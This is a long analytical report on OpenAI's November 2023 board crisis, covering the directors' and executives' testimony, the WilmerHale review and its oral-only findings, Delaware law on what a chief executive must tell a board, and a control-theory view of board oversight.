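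OpenAI's lawyers suggested that Toner's connections to Anthropic were a different problem. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the firing, the remaining directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made contact first. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

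The board was looking for a new leader in a crisis, so it had some reason to listen to a rival that could supply one. The merger talks are a fair reason to ask about Toner's sympathies, but they came after the vote and are not evidence that she voted to remove Altman in order to help Anthropic. That motive also would not explain why Sutskever, who did not want the merger, had been thinking about removing Altman for a year.

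### Why Murati and Sutskever wanted Altman back

The directors were counting on Murati. Much of their information had come from her, and they had named her interim chief executive in the document that dismissed Altman. According to Hagey, they would not explain themselves in public partly because they wanted to protect her as a source. Mowshowitz pointed out that this was no reason to keep the explanation from Murati herself, as they apparently did when they asked her to take over.

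The directors had told Murati more by the end of the weekend. Early on Monday 20 November, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". The message is good evidence that she had heard their case by then, whatever she had known on Friday, but it did not win her over. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages in 14 hours that night, Field reported, and she told him she hoped Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo Shear's appointment. Her signature was the first on the letter in which staff threatened to leave.

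Toner was scathing about this in her deposition. She said Murati wanted the board to legitimise its decision and did not understand that she herself had a "pivotal role" in doing so. Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and did not realise that "she was the wind." Toner also complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing.

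Toner's frustration is understandable, but she was asking a lot of Murati. To help the board, Murati would have had to tell hundreds of angry colleagues that she was one of the main sources against Altman, while the directors were still refusing to give their reasons. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors at one meeting that they would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

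Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said the company would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. The risk of collapse and the board's poor process are both reasons for bringing Altman back even if everything she had told the directors about him was true.

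In her deposition, she stood by her criticisms and said that the problems with Altman continued after he came back. Harrison Dupré reported that she answered "yes" when lawyers asked whether he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another.

Accounts conflict over what Murati had wanted the directors to do. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, the Khaleej Times reported. Sutskever told the court that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Toner recalled both executives saying that Altman was the wrong person for the job, and complained on the podcast that they had since tried to "minimize what they told us". Murati may have changed her mind when she saw the company starting to collapse, or she may have complained about her boss without expecting anyone to fire him. Either way, the conflict does not show that the events she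 described did not happen, though it is a reason to be careful with her account of her own part in them.

Sutskever's change of heart is easier to understand. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing, but within three days most of them were threatening to leave. He recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'".

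He denied under oath that he had been worried about losing his shares that Saturday, and his denial is hard to test. By the time of the trial his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, Reuters reported, and he thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had strong financial reasons to play down what he had written about Altman. He confirmed it instead, which makes that part of his testimony more credible.

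The staff letter is weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Toner said people inside the company heard that they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of OpenAI. She said some were about to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, and some feared retaliation if they opposed him and he came back. She was defending herself, and she could not know the motives of 700 people. But employees who had never seen the directors' evidence could not have been judging it when they signed.

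## What did the WilmerHale review find, and what did it leave unpublished?

The directors who stepped down in November 2023 demanded an outside inquiry as a condition of leaving, Ronan Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview about his *New Yorker* article. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported the planned inquiry at the time and warned that its results might not become public. The law firm WilmerHale completed the inquiry in March 2024. OpenAI then published a short summary, which does not answer whether Altman misled the board.

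### Who commissioned and oversaw the review

Early reports differed on what the inquiry covered. Fortune (2023) called it an investigation into Altman's conduct before his dismissal, while Platformer described an investigation into the events surrounding the firing. Under the first description, investigators would have to decide whether Altman had misled the directors, but under the second they could concentrate on how the directors reached their decision and whether the directors had the power to make it.

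According to OpenAI, the new board's Special Committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. WilmerHale went somewhat further and also evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior board, and others it came across itself. OpenAI has not published a conclusion on any of those issues individually.

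Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that Taylor and Summers interviewed several firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. D'Angelo, the only other director then, had voted for the firing and was therefore a witness to it.

Altman had helped put both men in that position. On 21 November 2023, he proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo in a text thread with Microsoft's executives. GeekWire described the thread after it became a trial exhibit. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He evidently saw Summers as a compromise rather than an ally, and the departing directors had agreed to the same three names. Even so, the subject of an inquiry should not help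 choose the people who oversee it.

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives. This was far more work than the independent directors had done before they voted. OpenAI has not disclosed whether WilmerHale questioned Kwon or the head of human resources, or whether it looked up the DSB's decisions on the three GPT-4 enhancements.

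Some witnesses may have held back. *An OA update*, an online commentary written as the inquiry was ending, repeated a claim that the investigators were not offering confidentiality. The claim is second-hand, but the practice would be normal, because a company's lawyers usually warn employees that the company can disclose what they say. Altman was running OpenAI again by January 2024, so an employee who criticised him to the investigators that month was criticising the chief executive to the company's lawyers.

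### The published findings

OpenAI's announcement of 8 March 2024 is about 800 words long, and roughly half of it summarizes the review. The Special Committee released the summary, so outsiders cannot tell which phrases are WilmerHale's and which are the committee's.

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman caused the events of 17 November. Altman used almost the same words in court two years later. Both sides can accept this wording because it does not assign blame; directors may lose trust in a chief executive who misleads them or in an honest one they misjudge. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

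In the finding most favourable to the directors, WilmerHale concluded that their public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". In it, they had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them. After reading the documents, WilmerHale accepted that this was their real reason for firing him. The finding does not establish that the accusation was correct, but it counts against the theory that the directors used candour as a pretext, for example to settle Toner's quarrel with Altman over her paper or to help Anthropic.

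WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever likewise testified that he had not expected employees to care much either way. The finding about management challenges suggests that complaints about how Altman treated his executives influenced the vote, although the directors' statement mentioned only his communications with the board.

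According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. WilmerHale was describing what had worried the directors, not certifying that the models were safe, that the accounts were in order or that investors had been told the truth. The finding therefore only partly supports Fortune's view that it laid to rest the speculation that Altman had done something nefarious.

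The list of audiences omits the board and employees such as Murati. The directors had complained about what Altman told them, not about what OpenAI told its customers. A reader can accept everything on the list and still believe that Altman wrongly told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements.

McCauley later testified that three DSB incidents contributed to the firing. This is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that the firing did not arise from concerns about "product safety," unless that term means only the danger posed by the models and not whether OpenAI followed its own safety procedures.

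WilmerHale's criticism of the directors was about procedure. They had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. Nadella later told the court that he never received a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and he called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". Altman described the events as an "incredible betrayal", as Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

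Altman did hear the general accusation after he was fired. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and his co-author Marantz described a tense call in which the board pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him replying, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters he did not recall saying it. The remark might have been an admission or an expression of exasperation.

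### What "did not mandate removal" means

WilmerHale found that the prior board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive for any lawful reason, including a loss of confidence, so the directors could have acted within their discretion even if they had misunderstood much of what Altman did. Conduct mandates removal only when it leaves a board with no acceptable alternative. Almost everything Altman's critics accuse him of would be misconduct, but not serious enough to mandate removal.

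Fortune misread the words to mean that the board should not have fired Altman. A board can be free to keep a chief executive or to dismiss him. The Japan Times (2024) more carefully wrote that the inquiry had cleared him of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". This is literally accurate, but a hurried reader is likely to remember only that WilmerHale had cleared him.

Some readers went further and inferred that Altman had not lied. They reasoned that a chief executive who lies to the board has to be removed, so if WilmerHale thought Altman did not have to be removed, it must have found no lies.

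This argument has some merit, because a proven, deliberate lie about an important safety approval would end most chief executives' careers. If WilmerHale had found an email in which Altman planned such a lie, it would have been awkward for the firm to write that his conduct did not mandate removal, and for the new directors to express "full confidence" in him the same day. The wording therefore makes it less likely that WilmerHale found evidence of that kind.

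But the argument assumes that lying to a board always requires dismissal, and directors do not have to follow any such rule. They are supposed to weigh what the chief executive did against what the organisation would lose without him. At OpenAI, most of the staff had threatened to leave. WilmerHale could have concluded that Altman misled the directors about one or two matters and still thought a reasonable board might keep him. It could also have found that his statements were false but that nobody could prove he knew that.

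Another possible reason the committee chose a standard as undemanding as "mandate" is that the inquiry was narrow. According to Mowshowitz's account of the *New Yorker* article, Taylor and Summers focused the inquiry on narrow claims of possible criminal conduct rather than on Altman's past behaviour more widely. If so, the finding may mean little more than that the lawyers found no crime. The claim needs better evidence, because Mowshowitz was paraphrasing other people's reporting and OpenAI described a broader inquiry.

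The absence of a clear exoneration is more informative than the word "mandate". The Special Committee was recommending that the full board endorse Altman's return, and a statement that he had not misled the directors would have been the best support for that recommendation. The committee published no such statement, even though it had three months of work by a large law firm to draw on. It may have wanted to spare the former directors, who had cooperated with the review, a public declaration that they were wrong. More likely, WilmerHale did not reach so clear a conclusion in Altman's favour.

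Altman's side can point to the vote of confidence. Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board had only three members before the elections announced that day, so "we" presumably included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. D'Angelo knew the prior board's evidence first-hand and could compare it with the review's outcome. His support does not mean he had come to believe what Altman told him in 2022 and 2023. After seeing the company nearly collapse, he could have thought that Altman had been unreliable and still thought that OpenAI could not do without him.

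### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and McCauley disputed the outcome in their article for *The Economist* in late May 2024. They wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols. They also reported that senior leaders had accused him of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying". The phrase Molo put to Altman two years later came from this accusation.

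They objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the review's conclusion and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public. They also argued that, whether or not such conduct would generally justify firing a chief executive, the dismissal was right in OpenAI's case because its board had a duty to protect a public mission and provide independent oversight. This was their best point, since a commercial board may tolerate an unreliable chief executive who makes its shareholders rich.

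Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine a few days later. They cited the scale of the inquiry and its finding about the directors' motives, and added that they had found Altman forthcoming during about six months of frequent contact with the company. Their experience carries some weight, because he now had to keep them informed and both had long experience of large institutions. It is less useful for judging the earlier disputes, because Altman had just lost his job over his candour with a board and then regained it, which gave him good reason to be careful with the next one.

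Taylor and Summers also overstated WilmerHale's finding. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" Altman's replacement. In the published summary, WilmerHale found only that such concerns had not motivated the directors. The summary contains no finding on whether a safety concern would have justified replacing him.

Neither pair went through the incidents one by one. Taylor and Summers could have explained what the documents showed about a specific accusation. They came closest when they discussed ChatGPT, but there they argued that the launch had seemed minor. Toner and McCauley may still have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them. The two pairs were therefore arguing about how much to trust an inquiry whose evidence almost no reader had seen.

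### Oral briefings and no written report

In 2024 most people assumed that WilmerHale had written a report and that OpenAI was withholding it. *The Japan Times* referred to "a report based on a monthslong investigation". Toner and McCauley made the same assumption in *The Economist*, even though they had been on the prior board.

Farrow and Marantz reported in April 2026 that no written report existed. Farrow told The Verge they had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's earlier investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports of hundreds of pages. Tech Brew repeated the finding but was summarising the same article, so it is not a separate source. OpenAI's 2024 statement is consistent with Farrow's account. The company wrote that WilmerHale had "briefed" the Special Committee several times, and it did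 not mention a written report to the committee.

The comparison with Enron and WorldCom is somewhat unfair. Both were listed companies that collapsed amid accounting fraud, and their shareholders and regulators had strong claims to a full account. OpenAI was privately held and still in business. Before the review, Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, gave the usual case for secrecy in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. He said boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege lets them keep any problems the firm identifies confidential, and that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

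OpenAI also had reason to be cautious. Musk had filed his first lawsuit just over a week before the summary appeared, and his team would have tried to obtain any written criticism of Altman from the lawyers.

Farrow said that many legal experts nonetheless found the lack of a written record extraordinary, and that people inside OpenAI were shocked by it. Their objection is compatible with de Bretteville's advice, which was about publication, because a company can keep a report confidential and still let every director read it. Reporting the results without a document was a poor choice for a review prompted by complaints that a board was badly informed, since a director who joins later has to rely on what the lawyers, or the two members who heard them, remember and choose to pass on.

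Accounts differ on who received the briefings. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received them. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow told The Verge that Altman's claim appears to be untrue, but that Altman might have been misinformed.

The only public support for the accusation is one unnamed person's account and Farrow's judgement of the evidence. OpenAI's summary neither confirms nor contradicts Altman, because it mentions only briefings to the Special Committee. Altman also said only what he believed, and he may not have been present. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who joined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary, should be able to settle the matter easily, since each knows whether she received a briefing. If they did not, they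 began overseeing Altman without hearing directly from the lawyers who had examined why their predecessors fired him.

Some board members told Farrow and Marantz that continuing questions about the review's integrity could create "a need for another investigation". Mowshowitz's description of the inquiry as "mostly fake" goes too far. The review concluded that the directors had described their motives accurately and acted within their powers. Both findings helped the people who had fired Altman, and a firm that only wanted to please him would have had little reason to make them. The better criticism is that the lawyers did a good deal of real work and OpenAI arranged for almost nobody to see the results.

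OpenAI's shareholders may eventually learn more about the review. Farrow suggested that if OpenAI listed its shares, shareholders might use section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which allows them to demand a company's records. They could not obtain a report, because nobody wrote one, but they might get some of the underlying documents. OpenAI would probably argue that privilege covers the lawyers' interview notes.

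### The trial and the SEC inquiry

The *Musk v. Altman* trial did little to fill the gap. Taylor took the stand on 11 May 2026, Wang reported, and was still testifying the next day. Press coverage of his testimony focuses on other matters, such as the February 2025 offer for OpenAI from a consortium led by Musk's xAI. DW quoted him as saying that the offer surprised him because a group of for-profit investors was trying to buy the nonprofit. None of his reported answers covers what WilmerHale told him.

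The jurors heard from Altman and several of the people who had accused him, but apparently not the results of the WilmerHale review, the one inquiry that had set out to compare their accounts with the documents. Attorney-client privilege may be the reason. Musk's lawyers could not easily have made Taylor repeat what the company's lawyers had said in confidence. OpenAI had its own reason to avoid the subject, because a party that relies on its lawyers' conclusions in court risks having to hand over the material behind them.

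An SEC investigation covered some of the same issues as the WilmerHale review. In February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled and was examining Altman's internal communications. The board's November statement had accused Altman of not being candid with directors, which raised the question of whether he had been candid with investors.

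WilmerHale's summary came out about a week after that report. Its reference to statements to investors doesn't answer the SEC's inquiry, because it concerns the directors' motives and not whether investors received accurate information. The SEC could have found fault with what Altman told investors even if the prior board had never considered it. No charge or settlement from the inquiry appears to have become public. The agency often closes investigations without announcing it, so this is weak evidence in Altman's favour, and it concerns what he told investors rather than the board.

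## What did Altman have to tell the board, and what could directors demand?

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the power to fire Altman, but OpenAI has published no finding on whether he had a legal duty to tell them what they said they hadn't been told. Delaware law governs that question, even though OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's dealings with its directors and officers. No court has ruled on these facts, so applying the law to Altman means reasoning from other cases.

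### Do the rules for businesses apply to a nonprofit?

Most Delaware cases about what managers must tell directors involve businesses with shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit is a nonstock corporation, which means it cannot issue shares. Delaware has no separate statute for nonstock corporations and applies its general corporation law to them, with exceptions. It does this through section 114, which *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law (2020)* calls a "translator" provision. For example, section 114 treats the law's references to stockholders as references to members.

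The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) exempts nonstock corporations from some rules but leaves the important ones in place. Section 220, on inspecting records, still applies. Section 141, on directors' powers, applies through its own clause on nonstock corporations. Section 144, on deals in which a director or officer has an interest, also applies to nonprofits, except for the option of asking stockholders to approve the deal.

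The Delaware Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a family foundation. The state's attorney general wanted the court to hold a charity's directors to the stricter rules for trustees. The court refused, because a founder who sets up a charity as a corporation has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law. But it added that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A fact about safety could therefore matter legally to OpenAI's directors even if no money depended on it.

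The larger difference is who can enforce the duties. Shareholders can sue on a company's behalf, but a charity's beneficiaries have to rely on the attorney general, a role the Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) restated in a case about another foundation. In *Oberly*, the attorney general objected that this left beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law plainly gives him the job. If the attorney general does not act, the main remedy against a chief executive who withholds information from the board is dismissal by the board.

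*Oberly* is also a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to sue over a lack of candour alone. Fred Kirby, who controlled the foundation, appointed his wife and children to run it with him and hid this from his fellow directors for two years. The trial judge spoke of his "deceits", but the Supreme Court declined to remove him because nobody had proved that the foundation lost money or that he gained any. But Kirby could replace the other directors whether they knew or not, so the secret did not deprive them of a decision. Altman's case is different because OpenAI's directors were supposed to supervise him and could dismiss him.

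### What a chief executive has to report

The Delaware Court of Chancery set out an officer's duty to inform the board most fully in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders had sued the former head of human resources at McDonald's, accusing him of letting a culture of sexual harassment develop and of harassing employees himself. The court allowed the claim to proceed and held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring them the information the board needs. If they see a sign of trouble that the board would want to know about, they must deal with it or report it upward.

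According to the law firm O'Melveny, the court reasoned that directors deal with a company only from time to time, while officers run it every day and are often the first to see a problem. Officers are also agents of the corporation, and an agent must pass on facts that he should know may affect his principal's decisions. An officer's oversight duty usually covers only his own area of responsibility, but a chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so Altman could not easily have argued that a safety review was outside his responsibility.

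The court issued its decision on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman would gain little by pointing out that some of the disputed events took place before any court had described an officer's oversight duty so fully, because the decision built on older law. Delaware's Supreme Court had already held that officers owe the same duties as directors.

A chief executive can fail to report what he should have reported without being liable for damages. An officer is liable for a failure of oversight only if he acted in bad faith, for instance by consciously ignoring a red flag. Forgetting to mention something or misjudging its importance is not enough.

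A separate line of cases covers personal conflicts of interest. The leading recent one is *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in June 2020. As Sherry (2020) recounts in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*, investors in the consulting firm Towers Watson accused its chief executive of negotiating a poor merger in exchange for a lucrative pay package at the merged company. He had not told the board about a presentation of the pay proposal. The majority found that, if the investors' account was right, the conflict would have been material to the board.

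A fact is material in this sense if it is relevant and important enough to matter to directors taking proper care over a decision. An undisclosed personal interest is material if a reasonable director would have regarded it as a significant fact in evaluating the deal. On that wording, a fact can be material even if the directors would have voted the same way after hearing it.

One of the five justices dissented in *Haley* because he thought the board already knew the chief executive would probably get a raise, so the details of the presentation added nothing material. The law firm Morris James points out that such cases are rare, and that courts have given less guidance on what directors must disclose to each other than on what companies must disclose to stockholders. That alone is reason to doubt confident claims that Altman did or did not break the law.

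### What the directors could ask for

Section 220(d) of the Delaware Code lets any director examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery. The company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas for most kinds of records a stockholder has to prove that their purpose is proper.

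The current text includes amendments that took effect in March 2025. The law firm Faegre Drinker attributes them to concern that inspections had become too burdensome for companies. Directors had strong inspection rights well before then. In a 2019 case involving John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, the court called those rights "virtually unfettered", according to Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*. According to LexBlog, a director does not have to sign a confidentiality agreement first, because directors already have a duty to keep company documents confidential.

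A director's right to information has some limits. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes from a 2016 case, *Chammas v. NavLink*, that directors should ask for the records they need and not for "all communications", which might include routine daily messages. A request for the DSB's decisions on GPT-4 would have been specific enough. Toner or McCauley could have made it alone, without a board vote or Altman's permission. The published accounts of the dispute mention no formal demand by any OpenAI director.

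A formal demand might not have been simple, because a subsidiary ran OpenAI's business. Section 220(d) covers "the corporation's" records, and the current Section 220 mentions a subsidiary's records only in the part about stockholders. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, so its directors had a good argument for getting the documents, but a reluctant manager could have delayed them. The Startup Fund's partnership agreement was even harder to demand, because Altman legally owned the fund and the agreement was not necessarily among OpenAI's records.

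The right to inspect records also does little to help a director who does not know something has happened, so the directors still depended on officers to tell them.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees. An outside director may take the chief executive's word that a safety body has approved a product, and does not become liable merely because the chief executive was wrong. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, boards may assume that their managers are honest unless they have reason to suspect deception.

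By autumn 2023 OpenAI's directors thought they had such grounds. Toner said that all four who voted to fire Altman had stopped believing him, and directors who disbelieve an officer can hardly claim to rely on him in good faith. They would have had to check whatever he told them before voting on it. This gives some legal support to their argument that a board cannot work with a chief executive it does not trust, though it does not establish that their distrust was justified.

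Directors also have a duty to stay informed. *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court case, concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream was contaminated with listeria and killed three customers. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no process requiring managers to report on it. Managers gave the directors favourable information and left out important reports whose findings were very different from what the directors were told.

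Blue Bell's directors replied that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court did not think this was enough, because managers at almost any company will mention some operational issue at every board meeting. A board has to try in good faith to set up its own system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks. Food safety was "mission critical" at a company that made almost nothing but ice cream.

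Like Blue Bell's managers, Altman briefed his board at length and, by McCauley's account, left out a breach of safety procedure. But *Marchand* also puts responsibility on directors, and OpenAI's apparently never required the DSB to report to them directly. Toner's remark that she was used to the board not being very informed criticizes Altman, but a lawyer could also use it to ask what she and the other directors had done about it.

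The directors have a decent answer, because the law requires an honest effort but not success, and Toner said they were already trying to set up better processes before the executives came forward. The *Marchand* court cited an earlier case in which a judge dismissed a claim against directors even though managers had intentionally kept information from the board's audit committee. *Marchand* also may not cover safety reviews like the DSB's, because Blue Bell had to comply with food safety law, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft had set up the DSB voluntarily. The nonprofit's duty to its mission is the best reason to think a court would treat AI safety as being as central to OpenAI as food safety was to Blue Bell.

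*Haley*, *McDonald's* and *Marchand* are also limited as precedents because the courts were deciding only whether the lawsuits could continue, so they assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The courts set out what officers and directors must do, but did not find that anyone in those cases had failed to do it.

### ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and the DSB

The complaint about the ChatGPT launch is legally the weakest. Delaware has no rule that managers must tell the board about every new product, and *Marchand* quotes an earlier decision under which directors cannot be expected to have detailed information about everything a company does. The directors had no vote pending on the launch. They arguably would still have wanted to know, given their public mission, and Zilis's account of the board's "extreme concern" supports this. But management expected a minor release, so Altman can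 plausibly say that he had no reason to think it would affect any of their decisions. His position was weaker in the following weeks, when ChatGPT's computing costs had become relevant to the Microsoft agreement that the directors were considering. To hold him liable, a court would need to find bad faith, and nothing in the reported testimony suggests it.

Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund was very probably material. The directors treated him as independent, and a reasonable director would want to know that he controlled a venture fund with OpenAI's name on it. OpenAI's reply that he had no financial interest is not enough, because section 144 refers to a director's "relationship or interest". If OpenAI made a deal with the fund, for example to license its name, the section would protect the deal if the directors knew of Altman's position or had it disclosed to them, and those without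 an interest approved the deal. The public SEC filing would not meet the disclosure condition unless the directors had seen it. The dissent in *Haley* would not help Altman either, since these directors seem not to have known even that he owned the fund. The legal consequences of his silence are less clear. Section 144 does not require disclosure. Without it, a deal loses one form of protection, but a court can still uphold the deal as fair. The current text expressly covers managers of another entity, while the version in force before 2025 referred to its directors and officers, which left slightly more room to argue about Altman's role. Under *Oberly*, a court that found no loss to OpenAI and no gain to Altman might criticise his silence but order no remedy.

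The law on the DSB approvals is clearer than the facts. Whether a safety body had approved changes to OpenAI's most capable model was plainly material to directors whose mission was to develop AI safely, and an officer may not knowingly give the board a false answer about it. If Altman knew that the DSB had approved only one of the three enhancements, he breached his duty. If he was honestly mistaken, he probably did not, though he had to correct the error once he learned of it. If he knew about the India release, he had to report it as a red flag, whichever company had caused it. GPT-4 Turbo is less clear because he reportedly misinformed Murati, not the directors. Treating that as a breach would stretch *McDonald's* beyond its facts, although one could argue that an officer who misleads a colleague on whom the board relies damages the reporting system he is supposed to maintain.

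The directors did not have to prove any of these breaches to dismiss Altman. According to the State of Delaware's guide to its corporate law, judges will not second-guess decisions such as hiring and firing executives if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and act with due care and in good faith. This business judgment rule applies even to decisions that turn out to be unwise. WilmerHale criticized the directors' haste, but its finding on their discretion fits the rule.

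### David Schizer's testimony

The trial did not directly test any of these duties, because the claim before the jury was breach of charitable trust, not a failure to inform directors. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* that Altman's ethics were at the centre of testimony on 7 May 2026. That day, the jurors heard an opinion on informing directors from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance.

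Schizer had also run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years. He had never testified as an expert before. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000 so far, Piedmont Exedra reported. Experts on both sides of a case usually charge for their time, so the fee is no reason to dismiss his testimony, but Musk's lawyers chose him and the questions.

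He described the customary practices of nonprofits, which differ from their legal duties. A nonprofit's directors, he said, oversee the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it themselves. One of the board's most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. If the directors decide that the chief executive is not advancing the mission, it is appropriate to dismiss him.

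Molo then asked Schizer to assume facts that Musk's side hoped to prove, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe, nor can it accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to TechCrunch, because OpenAI had told the public that it would put safety before profits.

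Schizer's reasoning is sound. A false statement is still false if nothing goes wrong, and a board that excuses it for that reason will find it harder to object to the next one. But his answer is easy to give, since hardly any governance expert would say that a board should tolerate lies about safety. The dispute is over whether Altman lied and whether the model went without a review, and Schizer could not help with either question.

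Much of his testimony was about money. He thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 Microsoft agreement and the company's 2025 restructuring without properly evaluating what it got in return.

Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, cross-examined Schizer and suggested that he lacked the expertise to judge OpenAI because he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value the company's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to say what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. This is a good answer on the duty to inform directors, which is the same whatever the company makes. It is less convincing on the Microsoft deals, where the value of the technology was part of the dispute.

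Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer said it could have had more money if the board had fulfilled its responsibility. In the reported exchanges, Jackson did not challenge Schizer's view that directors cannot accept false statements about a safety review.

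## How can management filter what a nonprofit board learns?

OpenAI's directors could legally ask for almost any document, but they met only occasionally and relied on Altman and his colleagues to tell them what had happened between meetings. Managers can give such a board a false picture of the company without lying, and sometimes without meaning to. Engineers who study accidents have worked out in some detail how the people in charge of a system come to misunderstand it, and much of their work applies to directors.

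### Oversight as a feedback loop

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. She uses "controller" to mean a person or machine that keeps a process within limits. A controller acts on the process through control actions, such as switching on a heater, and receives feedback on the result, such as a temperature reading. To choose the right action, it also needs a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state and how that state can change. This model can be little more than two temperatures, as in a thermostat, or a set of beliefs, as in a person.

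Many accidents happen because the controller's process model is wrong. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* thought its doors were closed when he ordered it to leave its mooring, and the order would have been correct if they had been. Leveson lists four mistakes that a controller with a wrong model can make: giving a harmful command, failing to give a necessary one, giving a correct one too early or too late, and stopping one too soon or continuing it too long.

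In Leveson's account, control requires a goal, a means of acting, a way of observing the process and a model of it. As controllers, OpenAI's directors had a goal in the nonprofit's mission and a powerful means of acting in the right to dismiss Altman. They could also question managers and refuse contracts. Their beliefs about the company were the model they based decisions on, and papers and briefings from management were supposed to keep those beliefs up to date. The board was much worse at observing the company than at acting on it, so its directors' beliefs fell behind events. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," so poor information would have limited a more experienced board too.

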